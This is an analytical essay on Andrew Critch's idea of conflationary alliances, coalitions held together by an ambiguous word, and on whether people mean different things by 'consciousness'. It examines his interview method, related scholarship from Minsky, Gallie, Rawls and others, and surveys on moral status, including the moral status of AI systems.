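# Conflationary alliances: Andrew Critch's account of coalitions held together by an ambiguous word

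## What a conflationary alliance is and how it holds together

A conflationary alliance is a coalition that is larger than it would otherwise be because its members use one word for different things that they value. Andrew Critch, who writes about AI safety, introduced the term in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 10 July 2023. His main case was "consciousness". He had spent years asking people to explain the word, and their answers varied more than most of them expected.

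Critch also wrote an introduction to a series of posts on the subject, *Conflationary Alliances*, in which his first example is justice. Two people may disagree about what justice requires and still both want more of what they call justice, which is enough for them to campaign together.

### Words, concepts and referents

The definition depends on distinguishing words, concepts and referents, which everyday talk blurs. A word is a sound or a string of letters, a concept is the idea a speaker attaches to it, and a referent is the thing in the world it picks out. When a child and a chemist both call what is in a glass "water", the child thinks of the clear stuff from the tap and the chemist thinks of a molecule, so they have two concepts with one referent. Referents can differ too. If a headteacher in Leeds and a headteacher in Texas both tell a donor that football builds character, they are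 using the same word for two different sports.

Only the headteachers can form a conflationary alliance. If they campaign together for a football fund, the campaign will end with the first equipment order, which will show that they mean different things by "football". The child and the chemist are talking about the same thing, even if they disagree about the nature of water. The two situations are easy to confuse because in both, two people asked for an explanation give different answers. The main objection to Critch's reading of his interviews is that he mistook the second situation for the first.

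### The mechanism

In a conflationary alliance, several groups value different things that all go by one word, X. When someone says that X is important or deserves protection, every group agrees, because each hears an endorsement of its own concern. This agreement doesn't require anyone to lie or compromise. If someone then spells out what X means, the groups whose concern falls outside the definition lose their reason to agree, and the coalition breaks into factions. Critch therefore holds that such an alliance grows "because of the confusion of meanings, not in spite of it".

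In a hypothetical town of 100 residents, everyone favours "heritage", but 20 mean the old buildings, 20 the local dialect, 20 the brass band, 20 the fishing fleet and 20 the annual fair. Each resident cares only about the one they mean. A motion that heritage deserves the town's money would win all 100 votes, but it would win only 20 if the council defined heritage as old buildings.

Suppose instead that every resident cares about all five things, though each still thinks first of one of them on hearing the word. The vague motion and the precise one now both win 100 votes, even though the word is as ambiguous as before, with the same five meanings in the same five groups. Between these extremes, the number of votes lost by being precise depends on how many of the five things each resident values. The table assumes that these values are spread evenly across the town and that people vote only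 for what they value.

| Things each resident values | Votes for "heritage", undefined | Votes for a motion naming one thing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

In general, if N people share a word with m meanings and each person values k of them, a precise motion keeps N × k/m supporters. Critch writes that the size of the alliance is a function of how many concepts people conflate with the core term. This holds for the top row, where a sixth group with a sixth meaning would add another twenty votes, but not for the bottom row, where anyone who would join for the vague word would also join for a precise one. So to show that an alliance depends on confusing a word's meanings, one has to know how much people care about the meanings that are not their own, as well as how many meanings there are.

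Even in the top row, the residents could be precise without staying split into five factions of twenty. Three of the groups could trade votes and pass a motion for buildings, dialect and band with 60 votes, or all five could agree to split the money. These would be ordinary coalitions, which people build openly every day. By using the vague word, the residents avoided the negotiation and the risk that it would fail.

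### Why nobody defines the word

Critch says resistance to precision can come from deliberate design or from natural selection among ideas. In the first case, an organiser picks a slogan that many groups can interpret in their own way, or tries to shift the Overton window (the range of positions people can voice without seeming extreme) so that asking for a definition looks odd or hostile. In the second, coalitions that happened to insist on definitions broke up early, so the survivors are vague even though nobody planned it. He also allows for habit and inertia.

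Design and selection should leave different evidence. If the ambiguity is designed, someone in the coalition can privately list the meanings and steers conversation away from them. If it results from selection, there should be many past coalitions that defined their terms and fell apart. Critch gives no evidence of either. He offers three short invented dialogues in which a speaker closes off an awkward question by calling consciousness a mystery. Raemon, a LessWrong user who commented when the site promoted the post, found the concept helpful but made the criticism, which seems fair, that the second half would not have persuaded a reader who did not already find the concept intuitive.

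Critch offers a logical argument in place of the missing evidence, writing that a persistent conflationary alliance "must, tautologically, resist the disambiguation of its core conflations". Part of this is a tautology. If a coalition exists only because of a conflation, it cannot outlast that conflation, so as long as the coalition survives, the conflation does too. But it does not follow that anybody resisted disambiguation. Perhaps nobody ever tried to define the word, or somebody tried and the audience lost interest.

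A coalition can also survive after its members learn that they meant different things by the same word, but it becomes a different sort of coalition. After ten years of meetings, the friends of heritage have a hall, a treasurer and many friendships, so some will stay even when they learn what the others meant by "heritage".

The claim is informative only if it predicts that members will resist attempts to define X more strongly than they would if no coalition depended on the word. This may well be true, but someone would have to check. Critch's remark that groups which resist clarification tend to last longer also needs evidence. One could just as easily guess that a group is safer if it settles its terms early, because it avoids a sudden split later.

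### Clarity against unity

In *Conflationary Alliances* Critch describes a continual tension inside such groups. Some members want to break the word down into the more precise ideas that different factions care about. But the group also needs its members to feel that they are on the same team and agree about what matters, because that feeling lets them trust each other and keep working. Critch wants readers who get impatient with sloppy language to have more sympathy for it, since it may be holding a group together. He thinks such alliances are more common than his readers realise, and he counts the LessWrong community itself as somewhat conflationary.

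Critch adds that he does not mean to introduce a new kind of deception that people don't already practise. That leaves open that some of what people already do is deceptive. An organiser who knows that the groups mean different things, and stays quiet to keep their votes, is misleading them. If the vagueness survived by selection alone, there may be no one to blame.

Critch's own rule is to avoid building alliances on conflation unless he is willing to acknowledge it, by saying that many people present may mean different things by X and that all of these meanings deserve to be taken seriously. In the invented town, the mayor would tell the meeting that some residents mean the buildings and others mean the band, and that the council intends to look after both. Residents who are indifferent to the band can accept that, and those who would resent paying for it have been warned. The alliance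 is then no longer conflationary in the strict sense, because its members know they want different things and have accepted a plan that covers both.

The rule has two weaknesses. People can satisfy it by being willing to make the statement, even if they never make it. And a general remark that meanings differ does not tell people which meanings they are supporting or who will get the money.

### What Critch could have cited

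Critch wrote the post partly because he had found no scholarly work on the dynamics of these alliances. He hoped at least to attract replies asking why he hadn't cited someone. A commenter on the post, johnswentworth, also thought the concept was new, though parts of it are decades old.

The closest match to Critch's idea comes from the study of public policy. Béland and Cox use the name "coalition magnet" for an idea that draws together groups whose interests would otherwise differ. The idea must be ambiguous or have several meanings, and policy entrepreneurs with enough power must use it to build a coalition. Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. The concept covers how Critch's alliance grows and how people can form one deliberately. Critch adds that an alliance can also form with nobody in charge, and that the coalition acquires a stake in staying vague.

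Béland and Cox may differ from Critch in emphasis because they study how ideas open a path for policy reform. Policymakers eventually have to state who gets what, so a policy coalition has to define its shared idea at a fairly predictable point, while a coalition around a moral word may never have to. Policy coalitions also leave written records. Mohun Himmelweit and Lee (2022), in *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*, used policy documents from Germany, England, South Korea and Japan to examine the role of coalition magnets in the uneven expansion of early childhood education and care. Critch has no comparable record of who used a word, when, and for what.

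The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made the same point about "consciousness" a quarter of a century earlier. Minsky (1998), in *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, described the word as a suitcase holding perhaps 40 or 50 different mechanisms, which people confuse because they have given them all the same name. Minsky (2005), in a draft book chapter titled *Part IV. Consciousness*, gave the example of a woman named Joan who is halfway across a street when she hears a car and decides to sprint. He lists 27 things she did, from recognising the sound to imagining what her friends would have thought of her had she died, and leaves the reader to decide which count as consciousness.

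Minsky also asks why such words survive, and has imaginary speakers answer. A psychologist suggests that vague terms make conversation easier because everyone shares the same kinds of jumbled ideas. An ethicist points out that law and morality need them to single out intentional acts. A psychiatrist wonders whether we use them to keep ourselves from asking too much about our own minds. The psychiatrist's answer is close to Critch's idea of resistance to precision, but here the vagueness protects a person's peace of mind, and nobody in Minsky's account gains an ally through it.

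People who share a valued word often fight about their differences, which raises a harder question for Critch about whether they are really unaware of them. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, asked why disputes over the proper use of words like "art" and "democracy" continue after everyone has noticed that other people use them differently. He imagined a sport with no points and no referee. Each team bowls in its own style, one for speed and another for direction, and each set of supporters calls its own team "the champions". A concept of this kind names a valued achievement with several parts, which people can rank in different orders. New circumstances can change what counts as achieving it, and each side knows that the others contest its use of the word. Gallie wrote that using such a concept means using it both aggressively and defensively.

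Members of a conflationary alliance do not do that, or there would be no alliance. But Gallie anticipated their case. He imagines a critic objecting that the supporters may be deluded in thinking that all the teams are playing the same game, in which case "the champions" merely hides two or more concepts that should have been distinguished. To exclude such "radically confused" concepts, he added two conditions. First, all the users must acknowledge the authority of one original exemplar, such as an early team whose play everyone admires or, for democracy, a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Second, it must be plausible that the users' rivalry sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved.

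A core term in Critch's sense is roughly one that these two conditions exclude. The conditions supply a test that his account lacks, which is whether the groups would all recognise a common model for the word. They also raise a problem for his opening example, "justice". Gallie lists social justice among the contested concepts, with one reading on which people get what they merit and another on which those who co-operate share out the means of a decent life. Liberals and socialists who argue over it know that they disagree, so "justice" holds together a conflationary alliance only among people who have not yet had that argument. One LessWrong user who reviewed Critch's post expected the kind of struggle Gallie describes over "consciousness" too. Because the word bears on moral worth, people have an incentive to fight over it and to broaden or narrow its use.

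Gallie hoped that once everybody recognised a concept as essentially contested, arguments about it would improve, because each side would come to treat its rivals' use as a permanent source of useful criticism. But he conceded that people who give up hope of converting their opponents may decide "to damn the heretics" instead. Critch worries that clarity will make a coalition drift apart, whereas Gallie worried that it would turn the parties against one another.

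In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch lists John Rawls's overlapping consensus, along with big-tent politics and pluralism, among strategies that tend to build conflationary alliances, "although not necessarily". Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, defines such a consensus as one in which opposing religious, philosophical and moral doctrines all affirm the same political conception of justice. Critch's qualification matters because the parties to an overlapping consensus agree on the content of that conception, though for different reasons, whereas members of a conflationary alliance mean different things by the same word.

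Rawls also wants the content to be public. Citizens must be able to affirm the principles, recognise them before one another, and cite them when they examine whether their institutions are just. He contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement based on self-interest or group interest, which lasts only as long as circumstances favour it. A conflationary alliance is about as dependent on luck, because it relies on nobody asking what the others mean by the shared word. If all 100 residents of the town wanted the old buildings restored, some to honour God and others to attract tourists, that would resemble an overlapping consensus, and a precisely worded motion would not weaken it. Politicians who appeal to shared values without ever writing them down may well slide into conflation, but what they then have is no longer an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense.

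People can also work together without agreeing on principles. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) is a sociological study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. The museum depended on amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators, a wealthy patron and a director, Joseph Grinnell, who had theories about evolution and habitat to pursue. These people wanted different things from the museum. They co-operated through what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs and robust enough to stay recognisable to all of them. Examples included specimens, field notes, the standard forms that collectors filled in, and California itself. The amateurs' maps of the state emphasised campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps divided it into ecological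 "life zones", but both had the same outline.

Like Critch's core terms, boundary objects mean different things to different groups, and the arrangement emerged from the work without any one person engineering it. But the collectors and the biologists had a common referent, since they were dealing with the same state and the same dead animals. Precision also helped them. Grinnell insisted on exact rules for labelling and preserving specimens, which an amateur could follow without knowing any theory, and Star and Griesemer credit those rules with much of the museum's success. He left people free to have their own reasons for collecting. Critch's tension between clarity and unity therefore applies only where a coalition leaves vague the thing each member joined for.

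A LessWrong writer has since added a related idea, the "moral homophone", in which two moral outlooks recommend the same conduct for incompatible reasons, so people mistake them for one. For example, one vegetarian may want to reduce animal suffering while another wants to stay healthy. Their choices would differ only if someone discovered an animal whose suffering lengthened human lives. The similarity is in their conduct, and defining the words more carefully would not expose the difference because both already agree on what a vegetarian diet is.

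Moral homophones threaten even a coalition that has passed Critch's test of clarity. Residents who want a church restored for worship and those who want it restored for tourism may agree on every word of the motion, then split when a hotel chain offers to buy the building. The writer advises questioning allies hard about their reasons early on, so that everyone can predict where the coalition will split. Critch responds to a similar danger by asking for more empathy towards people who leave their words vague.

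## Whether people mean different things by "consciousness"

"Consciousness" can hold a conflationary alliance together only if people mean different things by it. Critch claims that they do, based on conversations he had between 2008 and 2018, mostly while he was a doctoral student.

### The interviews

When people at academic and other intellectual gatherings began talking about consciousness, Critch joined them and tried to draw someone into a long conversation. He did not set out to run a study or call these conversations interviews. Most of the people he spoke with were academics he had met in graduate school, in cognitive science, AI, machine learning and mathematics. The conversations usually lasted one to three hours, though some took about 20 minutes because the person's idea was simple to describe.

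Early on, Critch would ask, "Are you conscious?" Almost everyone said yes. About three people said no or that they didn't know, and he left them out of his results. He asked the rest how they could tell, and they always answered that they just could. He then asked them to pay closer attention to whatever they could tell was there and describe what it was like. About a fifth felt unable to introspect, so he had them warm up on something easier, such as how their bodies felt.

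Critch's critics object to how he followed up on people's answers. When someone explained consciousness with a near-synonym such as "awareness" or "experience", he asked for the structure of the process instead. He wanted its moving parts and subprocesses, in enough detail that he could in principle write a program to check whether another mind or object had it. He often had to push back two to five times to get this kind of answer. If a person seemed to hold several views, he kept talking with them until they were fairly committed to one.

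Critch took few notes and does not remember who gave which answer. He suspects that he more easily remembers answers he heard more than once, and he apologises for not having done a proper anthropological study. When he described his method in an earlier version of the post, he mentioned only the request to look inward and the push-backs. He added the two opening questions and the exclusions later. The additions may well be accurate, but the last of these conversations took place about five years before he published anything about them.

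### The seventeen answers

Critch recalls 17 answers from roughly thirty conversations, none of which he heard from more than about three people. Some said that consciousness is introspection, in which parts of the mind observe and think about other parts. Others described a sense that their life has a purpose, which religious people might call having a soul. Others said it was pleasure and pain, the way some sensations are plainly good or bad in themselves. Two people chose proprioception, the sense of where one's body and limbs are. Two chose what Critch calls symbol grounding, the feeling that words and mental images connect to things outside the mind. One person chose the sense of balance, which goes away when you are dizzy.

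The number 17 depends on how finely one sorts the answers. Another listener might have counted introspection, perception of perception and awareness of awareness as one answer. The table groups similar answers, using Critch's rough counts.

| What the answer is about | Critch's answers | People |
|---|---|---|
| The mind observing itself | Introspection, perception of perception, awareness of awareness, memory of memory | 8 |
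| Feelings | Complex emotions, distinctive states such as hunger, pleasure and pain | 6 |
| Position in space | Proprioception, location of the mind behind the eyes, sense of balance | 4 or 5 |
| Being awake | Awakeness, alertness | 4 |
| The limits of the self | Uniqueness of one's mind, sense of which thoughts are one's own | 3 |
| Purpose | Purposefulness | 3 |
| Unity | Coherence of experience | 2 |
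| Words and the world | Symbol grounding | 2 |

One commenter thought about seven interpretations would cover the whole list, but some items on it, such as a sense of balance and a sense of purpose, have little in common.

After most of the conversations, Critch told people what others had said, and more than 80% of them seemed surprised. He takes this as a sign that people don't realise how far their meanings diverge. But someone who has spent two hours deciding that consciousness is introspection will be surprised to hear that somebody else chose balance, whether they think the other person means something different by the word or has an odd theory of the same thing. It would help to know whether people said "that isn't what I mean" or "that can't be right".

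### Meanings or theories

A LessWrong commenter called Paradiddle argued that Critch's question had produced the variety of answers. "Awareness" and "experience" are the shortest and most neutral words people have for consciousness. Most people share the idea that there is something it is like to be them. Philosophers call this felt, first-person side of experience phenomenal consciousness. If an interviewer refuses "awareness" and "experience" as answers and asks how consciousness works, people have to guess at a mechanism, and nobody should expect their guesses to agree.

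Other replies offered analogies. People asked to describe a refrigerator without using the word might call it a cold cupboard for food. Asked how its parts work, one may describe a fan and another a coolant, and some will be wrong, but they all have the same appliance in mind. Similarly, a cook can understand the word "heat" without having heard of atoms. If you forbade the cook's ordinary words and asked about the process, you might eventually hear about fast-moving particles, which are what heat turned out to involve but not what the cook means by the word.

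Matter before the discovery of atoms is a closer comparison to consciousness, because nobody then knew the right answer. People asked what ordinary matter was made of and how it worked would have given confused and conflicting answers, but they would all have been talking about the same thing.

Critch replied that his method did assume that what people call "consciousness" is a process running on matter, and that anyone who doubted this should doubt his conclusion. He said that people could all have described the same structure but did not, and that their descriptions were coherent and seemed to match things that happen in human minds. He therefore found it simpler to believe that they were accurately describing different things than that they were all failing to describe one elusive thing.

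Paradiddle agreed that consciousness is a physical process but said this doesn't settle what the word refers to. If Paradiddle's own consciousness turned out to be running on a bunch of grapes, the word would still refer to the same experiences. Experience is hard to analyse scientifically, but it isn't elusive in the sense Critch had in mind, since anyone awake can't help noticing it. The interviewees could have reported their experiences accurately and still been wrong about the processes in their brains.

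Paradiddle is right on the main point. Heat is also a physical process, and two people can have different theories of it without meaning different things by "heat". Nor does the coherence of people's answers show that they mean different things by "consciousness". People who describe a sense of where their limbs are have described something real, but they might still call someone who lacked it conscious.

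Critch could have tested whether his interviewees meant different things by "consciousness" by asking them about specific cases. Suppose an illness destroys a woman's sense of where her limbs are, but she still sees, thinks and feels pain. If an interviewee who had described consciousness as proprioception said that she was no longer conscious, then proprioception really is what he means by the word. If he said that she was still conscious, his description was a theory of consciousness or a favourite example of it.

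Commenters suggested other checks. One imagined scientists explaining consciousness in the sense of one of the 17 answers. If people who had given other answers then said they had meant this all along, they were probably referring to the same thing. Another asked how satisfied the interviewees were with their answers, since someone who ends with "maybe it has something to do with my body" is guessing.

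None of this proves that everyone meant the same thing. In Critch's paraphrase, the people who answered "purposefulness" thought that perhaps not even all humans have it. They can hardly have meant experience in general, since a person with no sense of purpose still has experiences. Doctors use the word in yet another sense when they say that a patient has regained consciousness. So the interviews make it plausible that "consciousness" has several senses, even among academics, but they do not establish that it has 17, or that most of the interviewees meant different things by it.

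### Doing without the word

One defender of Critch asked whether he had done anything more than follow the standard LessWrong practice of tabooing a word. The practice comes from *Taboo Your Words* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder. In his example, Albert says people have free will and Barry says they don't. Yudkowsky would have them describe what they think people have or lack without using that phrase or related words such as "choose" and "decide". Most philosophers, he says, would instead tell them to define "free will".

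This rule entitled Critch to refuse "awareness" as an answer. But Yudkowsky does not ask Albert to list the parts of free will, so Critch's request for structure was an extra demand. It turned a question about what "consciousness" means into a question about how consciousness works.

The commenter sunwillrise thought that even a ban on synonyms can do harm if it takes away the words people need to say what they mean. Some arguments last because two people define a word differently. Tabooing "sound", for example, will end a dispute over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Other arguments last because the concept matches nothing real. But people also argue about real things they don't yet understand, as cave dwellers might have argued over whether the stars were gods or fallen warriors. If they couldn't have pointed at the lights in the sky, they would have had only their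 theories to talk about.

In sunwillrise's view, consciousness is like the stars, but this assumes part of what is in dispute, because Critch thinks people are arguing over a definition. Finding out which of them is right requires a question that allows for both possibilities. Critch could have asked what would be missing from a person who had no consciousness, ruling out "awareness" and "experience" as answers but not requiring people to name any parts. Someone thinking of phenomenal consciousness could then have answered that nothing would hurt or look red to that person.

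### What the method may have removed

Another commenter doubted the answers themselves, because Critch had pressed people with several views to commit to one. If you ask someone for the most important thing about a car, they may say that it gets you from one place to another, but they wouldn't define "car" that way. Similarly, a person who thinks consciousness involves feeling, perceiving and reflecting might choose feeling when pressed, without thinking that it is the whole of consciousness.

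Matthew Barnett, also commenting on the post, was surprised that the list didn't include phenomenal consciousness, which he described as what "p-zombies" lack. P-zombies are imaginary creatures from philosophy that are physically just like us but feel nothing. Barnett wondered whether some people had mentioned phenomenal consciousness and Critch had translated their words into something more concrete.

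One of the answers hints at phenomenal consciousness. It begins "It's like something to be me" and goes on to mention bats. Thomas Nagel made that phrase famous in a 1974 article that asked what it is like to be a bat, and philosophers now use it to explain phenomenal consciousness. Critch lists the answer as detection of cognitive uniqueness, the feeling that one's mind is different from others. The two people who gave it may have meant that, but nobody can check without interview notes. Critch would also have pushed back on anyone who began with "experience", so phenomenal consciousness could have disappeared from the results even if every interviewee had started with it.

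The effect may have differed from person to person. In *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness* (2023), the LessWrong writer Rafael Harth divides people into two camps. If your friend John says he has a headache, you need to explain why he says so, since he may be lying to get some peace. If the headache is your own, the first camp thinks there is little more to explain than your claim to have it. The second camp thinks you have to explain the headache itself, because you can't be wrong about feeling it. People in the first camp could have given Critch a mechanism fairly easily, while people in the second would have kept saying "experience" until he pressed them for a different answer. Harth later commented that about half of people mean mostly the same thing by "consciousness", and that Critch's 17 answers are compatible with this, given how he collected them.

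A commenter called andzuck pointed out that many of the answers are compatible. This helps explain why one word covers them all, since a healthy, awake adult usually has most of the 17 things at once. But it does not show that the answers mean the same thing. An animal with a heart usually has kidneys too, yet "has a heart" and "has kidneys" mean different things.

The difference matters when something has some of the 17 things but not others, as machines may. In a November 2024 follow-up, *LLM chatbots have ~half of the kinds of "consciousness" that humans believe in*, Critch assessed the leading chatbots of the time against his list. He was at least 90% sure that they had each of eight items, including introspection, purposefulness and symbol grounding. He gave about even odds on six others, including pleasure and pain, and thought the chatbots probably lacked proprioception, awakeness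 and a sense of balance.

Those chatbots were conscious in at least eight senses if the answers are separate meanings and Critch is right about the machines. But if the answers are rival theories of felt experience, nobody can draw that conclusion without knowing which theory is true. One critic of the follow-up called the interview results almost entirely noise, produced by making people talk as though they had a detailed model of consciousness. Two days after posting the follow-up, Critch noted that it had been poorly received, particularly by readers who had disliked the first post.

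### What the public says

For *Consciousness: In Your Own Words*, Graziano and Christian (2022) paid 202 adults, about half of them in the United States, $1.07 each to say online, in their own words, what consciousness is. The answers averaged 41 words. Graziano and Christian sorted the ideas in them into eight categories, and one answer could fall into several.

Of the answers, 89% included the idea that consciousness is receptive, meaning that it takes in or possesses something, as when a person perceives, knows or feels. A third of people mentioned choosing or controlling actions, 24% mentioned social life or morality, 19% being awake or alert, 10% something mystical and 6% memory.

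The 89% figure is weaker evidence against Critch than it looks, because the heading is very broad. It covers both storing facts and feeling pain, which could easily be different meanings. Only 16% explicitly described subjective experience. Graziano and Christian suggest that people who wrote about awareness or sensory perception may have been trying to describe it too, but lacked the words. If all of them were, the share would rise to 74%.

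Critch and Paradiddle mostly disagree about how to count the answers that fall between those two figures. "Awareness" was the most common term in the survey, used by 62% of people. Paradiddle would count most of those people as referring to felt experience, whereas Critch would have asked them to answer again.

The survey more directly supports the complaint about pressing people to choose. Most answers combined several ideas, and nobody defined consciousness only as being awake or alert. One person began with being awake and aware of one's surroundings, then added knowing oneself as a being with thoughts, feelings and decisions to make. If pressed to pick one idea, that person might have chosen any of several on Critch's list.

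Graziano and Christian think of a word's meaning as a network of connected concepts, some of which come to mind more easily than others. Two people could have nearly the same network for "consciousness" and still mention different parts of it first. Critch would then have heard different answers from people who meant much the same thing.

One group did seem to attach an extra meaning to the word. Seventeen people, all living outside the United States, connected consciousness with morality. Sixteen of them were among the 67 participants aged 26 or under from other countries. Graziano and Christian think confusion between "consciousness" and "conscience" is unlikely to explain all the answers, because most also included the usual ideas. The participants' first languages may have contributed, since French, Italian and Portuguese each use one word for both, but that would not explain why nearly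 all 17 were young.

In an earlier study, *Folk intuitions about consciousness*, Graben, Hamburger and Knauff (2017) asked 445 people what consciousness is. The participants wrote a definition, gave one synonym, gave many synonyms or chose from a list. "Perception" came up most often overall, and the results from the four formats were highly correlated, so the public's answers are fairly stable when the format changes. But all four formats let people use the kinds of words that Critch ruled out, and none asked them to describe the processes that make up consciousness.

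*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) asked people the same questions about consciousness and digestion, including whether each needs a physical basis. Participants generally treated digestion as physical but were divided about consciousness, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more inclined to think consciousness is non-physical. Many people would therefore reject the assumption on which Critch based his interviews. But people can disagree about whether consciousness is physical and still mean the same thing by the word, just as the child and the chemist could disagree about what water is made of.

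## Whether agreement that consciousness matters depends on the ambiguity

People could mean different things by "consciousness" without any alliance depending on their confusion, but Critch argues that one does. In his account, people use the word for some inner process that they value, so they agree when someone says that conscious beings matter. He thinks fewer of them would agree if the speaker named a particular process, and that certain conversational habits discourage speakers from naming one.

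### Did the interviewees value what they described?

Critch's interviewees appear almost unanimous that consciousness is valuable, since in 15 of his 17 entries the speaker values what they describe. Critch doesn't mention value in the entry on coherence of experience, and he notes that he doesn't remember the person who chose the sense of balance calling it valuable.

But none of the questions Critch lists is about value. People may have said without being asked that they valued what they described, or he may have asked and left the question out of his account. The 15 statements use the same few words, so the wording is probably his. He also chose people who were willing to talk about consciousness for hours, and they may care about it more than most people do.

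"Valuable" is also ambiguous. A thing has instrumental value if it is good for what it brings, as money is, and intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, as pleasure seems to be. Someone recovering from vertigo may treasure a sense of balance without thinking a creature deserves protection for having one. Critch's title refers to "intrinsically valued" experiences, but he later allows that some people value consciousness as a component of intelligence. Those people might agree that consciousness makes humans smarter than other animals, but that gives them no reason to think conscious beings are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake.

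Some people don't value what they call consciousness. One LessWrong commenter used the word for felt experience but said that moral worth depended on self-awareness and coherent action, so even a p-zombie, which feels nothing, could count. If everyone attached the word to whatever they valued, this commenter would have used "consciousness" for self-awareness. Critch's claim is only about most people, so one exception doesn't refute it, but people evidently can learn the word some other way.

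### Is consciousness good in itself?

Philosophers who debate the value of consciousness usually specify that they mean phenomenal consciousness. Their debate is therefore a rough guide to whether people would still agree that consciousness matters if the word were unambiguous.

The philosopher Andrew Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, argues that phenomenal consciousness is neither good nor bad in itself. Defenders of its value had imagined the devil offering to make you the richest and most successful person on the planet in exchange for all your experiences. Almost anyone would refuse. Lee replies that this shows only that some experiences are worth having. By the same reasoning, existence would be intrinsically good because some ways of existing are good, and consciousness would be intrinsically bad because agony is a conscious experience. A philosopher in Hell,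 where everyone's life is endless pain and despair, might well conclude that consciousness is intrinsically bad.

Uriah Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness*, distinguishes the value of consciousness as such from the value of particular kinds, such as pleasure. To try to isolate the value of consciousness as such, he offers a choice between a procedure that permanently removes your experiences but changes your thinking and motivation as little as possible, and a life with considerably more pain and frustration than pleasure. Kriegel expects most of us to choose the unpleasant life, as long as the pain is not overwhelming, and infers that we value being conscious however it feels. But someone might choose that life for its good moments.

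Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) hold in *The value of consciousness* that experience is intrinsically valuable to the creature that has it. They think feelings, such as the unpleasantness of hunger, evolved as signals of what helps or harms an organism. Creatures that could feel then began to seek out good feelings for their own sake, which is why people go bungee jumping. Moncoucy and colleagues could be right along with Lee, though they seem to disagree, because they describe what matters to the creature, whereas Lee asks whether things are better because a creature is conscious. "Valuable" is therefore also ambiguous in the claim that consciousness is valuable, and fixing the meaning of "consciousness" doesn't resolve that ambiguity.

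Lee quotes the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who in 2006 came close to Critch's suspicion. Glover thought valuing mere consciousness has little appeal once people distinguish it from valuing higher levels of consciousness. He suspected the idea attracts people because they haven't made the distinction.

Yet much of the agreement remains once the distinction is made. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that consciousness makes it possible for a creature's life to go well or badly. You can ask whether you are better off than your neighbour, but not, in the same sense, whether you are better off than McDonald's. Lee writes that few philosophers think consciousness itself makes a life better, but that its ethical significance is widely accepted, including by people who deny that it is good in itself. These philosophers agree on its significance for different reasons, much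 like the parties to Rawls's overlapping consensus.

### Who would leave if the word were precise?

Some philosophers no longer agree that consciousness matters once the word is defined precisely. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on the moral status of AI, the more widely held view bases moral status on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Others think consciousness is enough without any pleasure or pain, and a few deny that phenomenal consciousness matters morally at all. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, which concerns lab-grown brain tissue, likewise treats it as controversial whether something that could see or hear, but never enjoy or suffer, would have moral status.

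Philosophers call an imaginary creature of this kind a Vulcan. One suggestion is that a Vulcan matters because it is consciously aware of its own interests. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* rejects a version of this, arguing that zombies can register their interests too.

Philosophers disagree about the moral status of Vulcans, but they need not disagree about pigs. Every sentient creature is also conscious, so people who care about sentience and people who care about consciousness can both want to protect a pig that suffers. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) makes the related point that even if sentience is what matters morally, consciousness would still matter as arguably its main ingredient. How much support people lose by settling on one definition therefore depends on which creature they are discussing.

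The strongest version of Critch's argument is hard to believe given his own numbers. About two of his roughly thirty interviewees said that consciousness was pleasure and pain. If each person cared only about the process they had named, only about two would support protecting creatures that feel pain. Surely far more would, since someone who thinks consciousness is introspection can still object to kicking a dog.

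Critch told most of his interviewees about the other answers, so he was also well placed to see whether agreement falls when people learn what others mean. He doesn't mention anyone deciding that conscious beings mattered less than they had thought.

Survey evidence also suggests that people value several mental capacities at once. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults how much each of eight capacities contributes to moral consideration (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The table gives the average ratings, on a scale that starts at zero.

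| Capacity | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 2.96 | 2.80 |
| Experiences that feel good or bad | 2.92 | 2.76 |
| Self-awareness | 2.90 | 2.87 |
| Free will | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| Subjective experience | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Motivation and action | 2.21 | 2.44 |
| Perception and awareness | 1.92 | 2.67 |
| Intelligence | 1.58 | 2.35 |

The public's average ratings are close together. If each person had valued one capacity and dismissed the other seven, most ratings would have been near zero. The researchers put less weight on intelligence and perception, but they also rated several capacities highly.

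People can value a capacity without wanting to protect everything that has it. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience for their respondents as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings. They asked whether people should protect the welfare of various things for their own sake. On a scale where zero is neutral and 2 is strong agreement, the public averaged 1.61 for animals, 0.10 for AI systems with subjective experience and −0.58 for AI systems without it. Respondents supported protecting AI systems more if they had subjective experience, but still far less than animals. The environment averaged 1.59, so people don't reserve protection for things that have experiences.

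The weak support for machines could mean that precision drives people away, as Critch predicts. But nobody in the survey answered the same question with "conscious" left undefined. A better experiment would randomly assign each person one of three statements: that conscious machines deserve protection, that machines with felt experience do, or that machines with introspection do. If Critch is right, clearly more people should agree with the first statement, which leaves "conscious" undefined.

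Existing surveys can't replace that experiment. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a nationally representative US survey in which 38% of people supported legal rights for sentient AI. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 48% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment. The difference might come from asking about "subjective experience" instead of "sentient" AI, or about "protection" instead of "rights".

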